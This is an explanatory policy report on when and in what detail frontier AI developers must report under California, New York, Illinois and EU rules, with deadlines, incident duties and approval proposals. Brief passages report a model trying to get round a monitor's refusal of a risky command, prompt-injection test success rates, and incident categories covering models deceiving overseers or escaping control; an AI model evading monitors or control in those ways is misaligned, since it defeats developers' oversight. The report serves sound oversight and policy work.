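# When, and in How Much Detail, Frontier AI Developers Should Have to Report

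## What a disclosure rule has to decide

Frontier AI disclosure rules require developers of the most capable AI models to report what each model can do, which dangers they tested for, what safeguards they put in place and what went wrong in use. The rules apply to models above a size threshold. California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model, and companies that have signed the EU Code of Practice give a Model Report to the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. These rules are all recent; California enacted its law in September 2025.

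### Why governments want the reports

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, including what data went into training, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers often keep such information to themselves, so policymakers sometimes lack evidence they need for a decision. Regulators usually cannot gather it themselves, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that they have no independent way to learn which systems a company runs only in-house. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers should report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. They expect developers to benefit too, through better-informed decisions about risk.

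California produced a much longer official case. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, and asked a group of experts for advice instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on history. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt about the harms of smoking while their internal research confirmed them. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The group adds that AI companies need not share those motives. Two industries picked for their bad behaviour also cannot show how often private knowledge stays private. But the cases do support the narrower claim that a company that knows more about a risk than anyone else, and earns its money from the product, can keep policy behind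 the evidence for decades.

The group's more practical argument is that governments need the information in these reports. A government should check AI systems before it buys them, needs to know what developers already do before it adds new policy, and has limited enforcement staff who need to know where to look. Bommasani and colleagues expect the cost to be modest, since companies already produce much of this information for their own operations.

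None of that shows that reporting has to be compulsory. California's legislature relied on the record of voluntary reporting to justify making it so. In the act's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces from the official text, legislators wrote that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

The measurements mostly support them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies for openness and found an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall may come from rewritten indicators and the addition of new companies. Comparisons within the 2025 edition avoid this problem. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens to a model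 after release. A company's disclosures can also change from one model to the next. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gives the example of Meta. The company's documentation for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source (67 per cent came from CCNet, a filtered crawl of the web), but its documentation for Llama 2 mentioned only a mix of public sources.

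Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, are less optimistic about the burden. Demanding a report is easy, but the agency has to know what to ask for, and somebody has to check the answers. Their example is a 2020 executive order that required US federal agencies to publish inventories of their own AI uses. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one, and Customs and Border Protection declined to count its face scanning as AI. If public bodies with no product to sell report their own uses this poorly, a legal duty alone probably won't make developers' reports complete.

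### Models, checkpoints, configurations and systems

The Customs and Border Protection episode was a dispute about a definition, and the word "model" could lead to a similar one because people use it for several different things.

In the narrow sense, a model is a trained network with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved state is a checkpoint. The checkpoint that went through safety tests may differ from the one that customers get. A configuration is a checkpoint plus the settings it runs under: its reasoning effort, tools, standing instructions and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and restricted access. The harness is the software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions.

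A system is the full set of components that a customer uses, and it can include more than one model. When GPT-5 was released in August 2025, it consisted of a fast model, a reasoning model, a router that chose between them, and some smaller fallback models, according to the AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026). OpenAI's main tests covered particular models in that system.

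A test result is hard to use without its configuration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard records of AI test results, gathers 213 published results for GPT-5. Of these, 202 omit at least one of two basic settings: temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the maximum length of an answer. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, three organisations report scores ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. Different settings, different scoring or something else might explain the gap, and a reader without the settings has no good way to tell. But outside parties produced 186 of the 213 results, so a reporting duty that binds only developers would not fix most of these omissions.

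Reports also mix compliance data with performance data, and the two are worth separating. Compliance data show whether the developer did what it had promised, including whether it ran the assessments required by its safety framework (its written procedure for managing catastrophic risk) before the decision they were supposed to inform. Performance data show how the model behaved, including its test scores, the share of harmful requests it answered, and its failure rates in use. A developer can follow its framework fully and still release a model that fails often if the framework requires too little, or it can skip an assessment on a model that turns out to be harmless. California's act covers both kinds of data by forbidding large developers to make false statements about compliance with their frameworks and requiring summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

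A disclosure rule also has to decide who receives the report. A transparency report goes on the developer's website, where it can reach the citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups who, according to Bommasani and colleagues, are often the first to spot a harm. A confidential filing goes to an agency and can include material that would help competitors or attackers. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, amendments to California's bill removed risk assessments of models for internal use (a developer's use of a model for its own work) from the public requirement and instead required a confidential summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

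### From model cards to legal duties

The documents began as a voluntary practice, prompted by concern about bias. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model carry a record of one or two pages, listing its version, intended uses, test data, and results by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The proposal followed a finding by Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face. Meta introduced system cards in February 2022 because a product often combines several models with other software, and a card for one model leaves out much of what the product does. OpenAI made a similar point to NTIA, saying that a system's effects depend partly on use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. By 2025 the system cards of OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting tests of whether a model could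 help someone make a biological weapon. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most cards still concentrate on the underlying model and omit things like isolation, logging and rate limits, and that only a few record failures and changes after release. California's act then made the practice mandatory but did not require a new document, since a system card or model card that contains the required items counts as the transparency report.

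### The five decisions

Anyone who drafts a reporting rule for these models settles five things, on purpose or by default.

1. The unit reported on, which can be a model, a checkpoint, a configuration or a whole system.
2. The triggering event. Candidates include the end of training, the first internal use, release, an incident, a date in the calendar, and a substantial modification, meaning a change to a released model large enough to require a new report.
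3. The deadline, which can fall before the event as well as after it.
4. The required fields. For models in internal use, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, which is a mixture of performance and compliance data.
5. The recipient: the public, an agency, or some narrower group such as auditors.

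Bommasani and colleagues give a similar list for adverse event reporting, the collection of reports on harm after release. Their list covers the events, the information, who must or may report, and who receives the result, but has no separate entry for the unit or the deadline. The list above leaves out who reports because frontier laws mostly settle that with thresholds (in California, the 10^26 operations and, for the heavier duties, annual revenue above $500 million).

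These choices constrain one another. If the trigger is first internal use, the report cannot cover how customers use the model, because it has no customers yet. If the recipient is the public, the report cannot safely describe an unrepaired weakness in enough detail for someone to exploit it. If the unit is the model, the "rate of compliance with harmful requests" has no single correct value, because each configuration has its own rate and the developer can choose which one to report.

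### Before release or after it

The hardest of these choices is timing. Developers can measure how much use each configuration gets only after release, when a report can no longer prevent that release. Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can predict the kind or size of a system's effects, and they warn that disclosures based on such forecasts will be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues had noticed the same problem with face recognition, where the errors surfaced only once the products were in use. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model after a bad report, but it cannot undo harm already done or take back weights it has published.

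In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a frontier model on 1 February 2028, its staff start using the model on 15 February, and the developer releases it on 1 May. The developer offers a single checkpoint in four configurations. A, B and C have the normal safeguards and differ in settings such as reasoning effort and tools. D has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted customers.

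| Configuration | Share of use after release | Harmful test requests it complies with |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2% |
| B | 25% | 0.5% |
| C | 14% | 1% |
| D (vetted customers, fewer safeguards) | 1% | 8% |

The developer can fill in the right-hand column before 1 May, because it comes from tests. It can only guess at the middle one.

Suppose the rule requires one figure for the whole model. The developer could defend 0.2 per cent, for the configuration that it expects to be the most popular, or 2.4 per cent, the plain average of the four, or 8 per cent, the worst. The most informative single number is probably the average weighted by use:

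0.60 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.14 × 1% + 0.01 × 8% = 0.465%

Even the weighted average assumes that harmful requests are spread over the configurations in the same proportions as ordinary ones, and nobody can calculate it on 1 May. It would also rise to about 0.78 per cent if D grew to 5 per cent of use at A's expense, even if the weights, the settings and the safeguards stayed the same.

D accounts for 1 per cent of use but about 17 per cent of the weighted average, so a report that covers only the popular configurations misses a large part of that average. But D's 8 per cent compliance rate may not be a failure, because a vetted security researcher may need answers that the developer refuses to everyone else, and a standard test set would score those answers as compliance with a harmful request. The figure means little unless the same report also describes D's safeguards and customers.

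The timing of a report matters as much as its percentages. A report due on the day of release arrives 90 days after training ended and 76 days after the developer's staff began working with the model. A report on the first three months of actual use can include the true shares, but it cannot appear before 1 August, when customers will have had D for 92 days.

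## What current laws require, and by what date

Three US states and the European Union have reporting duties for frontier developers. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first of the three state laws, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from the text of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Davis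 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using the same core template, and whole paragraphs match word for word.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out steps and deadlines for meeting that obligation for the companies that sign it.

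| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Frontier model, or a substantially modified version | As California | As California | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
| Main trigger | Deployment to a third party | As California | As California | Placing on the EU market |
| Deadline | Before or at deployment | As California | As California | By placing on the market; up to 15 business days later in some cases |
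| Required fields | Seven basic items; large developers add four summaries on catastrophic risk | As California | As California, with machine-readable summaries | Why the risks are acceptable, mitigations and their limits, outside evaluations, plans for the next six months |
| Repeat filings | Internal-use summary every three months | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and, from 2028, a yearly audit | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
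| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
| Recipient | Public website; Office of Emergency Services | Public website; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Public website; Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
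| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### The state transparency report

All three states require the report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each large developer explains in its own framework when a modification is substantial. The report can go online at the same time as the model. No agency has to read it first, and none of the acts gives an agency a waiting period in which to object.

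A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company's own staff are not a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger this report. Giving the model to an outside group mainly to have it developed or evaluated doesn't trigger it either. Illinois adds "researching" to that exception, which could matter if, for example, a developer gives a university early access to study how people use the model. In Illinois the developer can cite the exception directly, while in California and New York it would have to argue that the study is a form of evaluation.

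The threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train falls below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the developer must report when it deploys the result. A company can be a "frontier developer" before it has a frontier model, since the California and New York definitions cover anyone who has begun training and intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold.

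Every frontier developer has to publish seven items:

1. its website
2. a way for people to contact it
3. the model's release date
4. the languages the model supports
5. the kinds of output it produces
6. its intended uses
7. any general restrictions or conditions on use

A developer could fill in all seven items without having run a safety test. Only large frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates, must report safety information. They add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks for that model.

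"Catastrophic" risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A report can therefore leave out bias, small-scale fraud and most ordinary product failures and still be legally complete.

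The acts prescribe no length, test or score for the summaries, and only Illinois prescribes a format. The developer in the earlier example could satisfy the list with one overall conclusion for configurations A to D, provided that the conclusion did not mislead. All three acts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

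### Summaries on internal use

Large developers must also send California, New York and Illinois a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, by default every three months. In California, the developer may choose another reasonable schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the developer must request such a schedule and get the New York office's agreement. In the Illinois law, "agreed upon by the Agency" might apply to the schedule or only to later updates of it, so a developer that wants a slower cycle there would be wise to get the Agency's agreement.

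The reporting interval is less strict than it sounds, because developers only have to summarise assessments that exist, and the acts set no date by which a developer must have assessed a particular model. That date has to come from the developer's own framework, which must describe how the company assesses and manages risks from internal use, and which the developer must follow. A developer that commits in its framework to assessing a model before internal use begins will therefore have something to report in the first quarter, but one with a vaguer framework may have nothing to report for some time.

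New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's business names, offices, main owners and contact people. This filing has little to do with safety, but it gives the agency a list of the companies that should be sending it reports. The statement lasts two years in New York and one in Illinois, unless ownership or the other details change sooner. Both states charge each large developer a share of the cost of running the scheme. California's act has no equivalent.

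### The EU Model Report

The EU's rules cover smaller models than the state laws do. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the safety chapter's drafters said they wrote that part of the Code for about 5 to 15 providers, but were not confident that the threshold would continue to cover so few.

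Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds providers whether or not they sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act's duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is unclear in practice, and that signatories gain legal certainty and a lighter administrative burden. It describes the benefit as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will take adherence to the Code as showing compliance with the Act. The Code's own wording is weaker, stating that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories should probably treat the Code as the best available way to show that they meet the Act, but not as protection from enforcement.

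A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report must contain much more than the American summaries. In it, the developer must justify its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe its safety measures and their limitations, include any available reports from independent evaluators, and outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

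A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification of the risks and any information on material changes to the risk landscape. The description of the model, the details of the safeguards and the outside evaluations can come later. The AI Office could therefore lack much of the evidence for the developer's conclusion during the first three weeks after release.

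Once a developer has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its justification, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish an update. More training, new tools, extra computing power at the time of use, a material change in how people use the model, or a serious incident could all provide those grounds. But if the developer is deliberately changing a model on the market, it must finish the update before it supplies the changed version. After confirming an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access.

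Under the second deadline, a developer must update its reports at least every six months, but only for its most capable models on the market. No update is due if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools and permissions have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model is less than a month from the market, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model for every systemic risk. The first exception will often apply to a product that the developer leaves unchanged, so "at least every six months" is a poor guide to how many reports the AI Office will get.

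The Code's deadline for the developer's safety framework is earlier. The developer must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of confirming it.

### Incident deadlines

The state laws have identical definitions of a "critical safety incident", and four kinds of event qualify:

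- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

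Only the last of these can happen without injury or large loss. If thieves copied a model's weights and did nothing else with them, the first item would not apply.

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, the 72 hours can also run from when the developer determines that one has occurred. The 72-hour period can start before California's 15 days do. If a company has strong evidence of an incident on a Monday but spends ten days confirming it, its report is due that Thursday in New York and Illinois. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it finished investigating, because the act doesn't define "discovering".

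If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. This doesn't have to be the office that collects ordinary incident reports. An ordinary report is short, with the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a plain description. The reporting forms in all three states also record whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

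The EU Code sorts incidents by harm. The developer counts from the day it becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out
- ten days for a death
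- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations

For a death, the EU deadline is later than New York's, but the Code covers many events that no state act does, including a theft of model weights that injures nobody. The Code also requires more detailed reporting. The first report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final version with a root cause analysis within 60 days. That final report is more useful than a quick notice for learning why a model failed, and the American acts require no equivalent.

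### Penalties

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or file a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. Only each state's attorney general can bring these cases. A missing or false disclosure statement costs an additional $1,000 a day in New York and Illinois.

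In all three states, the main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish the seven basic items and report critical safety incidents, but the acts set no civil penalty for failing to do so. Probably few companies of that size can afford to train a frontier model, so this may affect few developers for now. It would affect more if training became cheaper and the revenue threshold stayed the same.

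For a company just above the revenue threshold, California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is for breaching the Act, since the Code is voluntary. The Commission can also request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. It could first use these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

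### Start dates, and what could still change

All of New York's article takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers have to prepare before then, because they need a disclosure statement on file to operate lawfully that day. WXXI News (2026) reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* that developers must register from November 2026.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the disclosure statement is due from that date. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. The Act sets no separate date for incident reports and internal-use summaries, so the 2027 date should apply to them.

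The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is disputed. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note from before the governor signed the bill, gives the date as 2028. But the subsection on the report has no 2028 date, while the subsections on frameworks and audits both do. This suggests that reporting starts in 2027, at least for the seven basic items. A large developer has a better argument for delaying the risk summaries, because they refer to assessments under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. California already requires the same developer to publish those summaries, so the practical difference for 2027 is whether it must also supply them in machine-readable form.

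New York has the widest power to add to its own rules. Its office may adopt regulations and consider additional reporting, including of information after a critical safety incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It cannot change the thresholds itself.

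Each state's law also includes provisions for a federal reporting regime. California and New York allow their agencies to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as their own. A developer that follows the designated document satisfies the state's incident reporting duty, though New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois exempts developers from its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. California's act states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

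In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not add to or remove any of the legal deadlines above.

### A calendar for the invented model

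The calendar below applies these laws to the developer in the earlier example. We assume that it is a large developer, does business in all three states, has signed the Code, and releases the model in the EU and the US on the same day. It filed its first state disclosure statements on 1 January 2027 and sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. The dates follow the laws as they stood in October 2026 and count Monday to Friday as business days, with no adjustment for public holidays.

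| Date | What the developer owes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | Published framework; renewed disclosure statement; start of the yearly audit duty | Illinois |
| Before 1 February | Notice to the Commission that the model will exceed 10^25 operations | EU |
| 1 February (training ends) | Nothing | – |
| 15 February (internal use begins) | Nothing on the day | – |
| 28 February at the latest | Framework confirmed, within four weeks of the notice; the AI Office gets access within five business days of that | EU |
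| 31 March | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment | All three states |
| 1 May (release) | Public transparency report | All three states |
| 1 May (release) | Model Report, or an interim version | EU |
| 22 May | Full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts the delay | EU |
| 30 June and 30 September | Further internal-use summaries | All three states |
| 1 November | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | EU |
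| 31 December | Fourth internal-use summary | All three states |
| 31 December | Last day to have hired the first auditor | Illinois |
| 1 January 2029 | Renewed disclosure statement | New York and Illinois |

The first state filing that could mention this model arrives 45 days after staff begin using it, and only if the developer has carried out an assessment. The Commission learns of the model much earlier, because a company that plans a run of more than 10^26 operations knows from the start that it will pass 10^25 and must notify the Commission within about two weeks of settling on that plan.

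Configuration D could bring the release deadline forward. Its vetted customers are third parties, so giving them the model counts as deployment if they use it for their own work. If the developer had opened D on 1 April and the other configurations on 1 May, the transparency report would have been due on 1 April.

After release, the state laws do not require a filing when the split of use among the configurations changes. If D grew from 1 to 5 per cent of use while the model and its settings stayed the same, no state filing would be due. In the EU, the same growth would require an update only if it materially undermined the case that the risks were acceptable. The November update would probably not be due, because the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools would not have changed.

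An incident triggers further deadlines. Suppose the developer learns at noon on Monday 5 June 2028 that a loss of control of the model has killed someone and that other people are in imminent danger. It must tell an appropriate public authority by noon on 6 June, and report to New York's office and to the Illinois agency and attorney general by noon on 8 June. Its first report to the AI Office is due by 15 June, and its report to California's Office of Emergency Services by 20 June. If the developer resolves the incident on 30 June, its final report to the AI Office, with the root cause analysis, is due by 29 August.

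## Reporting before release

On the calendar above, the developer publishes its transparency report on 1 May 2028, the day customers get the model. By then it has already decided to release the model. The results in the report could have influenced that decision only if the developer had them beforehand, and outsiders would also have needed to see them by then to have any influence.

### From checkpoint to release

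A developer that wants its report to describe the model it actually releases would work through six steps:

1. Fix the candidate checkpoint, along with the settings and safeguards it will run under, and stop changing them.
2. Run its own tests on that candidate.
3. Give outside testers access, with enough time and information to check the results and try attacks of their own.
4. Write the report.
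5. File it with an agency, publish it, or both.
6. Release the model.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of what a developer's own tests involve. The tests cover what the model can do, how firmly it refuses harmful requests and how it behaves when something blocks its task. In one test, a second AI model refuses the tested model permission to run a risky command. The tested model passes if it stops or looks for a safer way to do the job, and fails if it retries much the same command or exploits a gap in the checking system. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

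OpenAI ran many of these tests without the filters and monitors that protect the finished product. A tester who attacks only the finished product may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped the attack.

Outside testers can be companies or government agencies. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tried to redirect Astra with instructions hidden in the material the model was working on. It estimated a success rate of 8.5 per cent with 15 attempts per scenario, against 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The US government's main tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily agreed to give it access before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let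 US government test AI models*.

A developer may have to go through this procedure more than once. If a test exposes a problem and the developer trains the model further, the earlier results apply to a checkpoint it no longer plans to release. It should then repeat the tests, or at least explain why the extra training could not have changed the results. A developer close to its launch date will be tempted to explain instead of retesting.

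### Why the report should come first

Finding out that a product is dangerous doesn't help the people it has already harmed. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models before release, gives the example of a medicine sold in 1937. The S.E. Massengill company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of its liquid sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, and then put it on sale. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. Nobody tested the drug for toxicity until doctors had reported deaths, though the same test would have found the poison before the drug was sold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left, but more than 100 people died.

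A developer that gets a bad result before release can delay the model, add safeguards or restrict who gets access. OpenAI did all three with Astra. In August 2026 it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it limited the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers.

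OpenAI would have had those test results with or without a duty to report them, so the Astra case supports early testing more than early reporting. Reporting lets someone with less reason than the developer to want the release examine the results. An agency or an independent researcher may notice that a test is weak, or disagree that the remaining risk is acceptable. Having to persuade such a reader may also make the developer more careful. But the reader's objections have to reach the developer while it can still change its plans, which is the best argument for reporting before release.

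### Approval for cars and medicines

American car makers certify their own vehicles for crash safety, and the government checks afterwards through tests and defect investigations. For emissions, however, the Clean Air Act forbids the sale of a new vehicle until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued a certificate of conformity. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026) explains that the manufacturer submits its own emissions data and the EPA runs tests to confirm them.

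The state laws on frontier AI resemble the crash safety rule. A developer publishes its report and releases the model, and the attorney general can sue later if the report was false or missing. A rule modelled on the emissions certificate would prohibit the developer from releasing the model until an agency had accepted its evidence.

Drug approval shows why the length of an agency's deadline matters. After the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to reject one. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects (mostly outside the United States), Congress extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials to test whether a drug was effective as well as safe. A deadline protects companies from an agency that never decides, but if it is too short, unsafe products can go on sale because the agency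 ran out of time.

### Proposals for approving AI models

*Certified Safe* borrows mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. A developer planning to train a model above a large computing threshold would first need a Training Authorization. Its application would describe the model, the training timetable, the expected growth in capabilities, and the safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would set requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions for releasing the model.

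The requirements and experiments are the hard part, and *Certified Safe* lists both among its main challenges. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one, because engineers understand how speed and construction affect the damage, but nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a language model refuse a request.

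Stanovsky and colleagues gave 11 models 160 harmful requests, each worded in 20 slightly different ways. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 per cent between wordings, and one model's varied by as much as 20 per cent. They conclude that regulators should not base approval on such tests. But these were fairly small models, and another AI model marked the answers, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models. The experiment better supports a narrower rule, that regulators should not approve a model based on one score from one wording.

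*Certified Safe* also cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the 346 people killed in Indonesia and Ethiopia when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the FAA certified in 2017, crashed. Aircraft certification probably prevents many accidents, but the domestic death count makes it look more effective than it is.

According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), some members of the Trump administration had described their plans as an "FDA for AI". But the order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary framework and does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September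 that the administration had finalised the framework in August but had not published it.

Other proposals would go further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* covers a House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) covers a draft under negotiation in the Senate. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft that Anthropic has circulated. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's plan, and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a new expert group's advice to Governor Newsom.

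| Measure | Status | Before release | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Signed June 2026 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Nobody |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Introduced November 2026 | Review by the National Security Agency (NSA) for 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The government, through NSA recommendations that the developer must implement |
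| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | A duty of care for AI companies | The federal government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Risk tests, a public report and regular outside reviews | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Framework, not yet a bill | Proof of safety in government test facilities, for high-risk systems | The federal government, by withholding approval |
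| California recommendations | Published November 2026 | Independent tests throughout training and development | The state, in an emergency |

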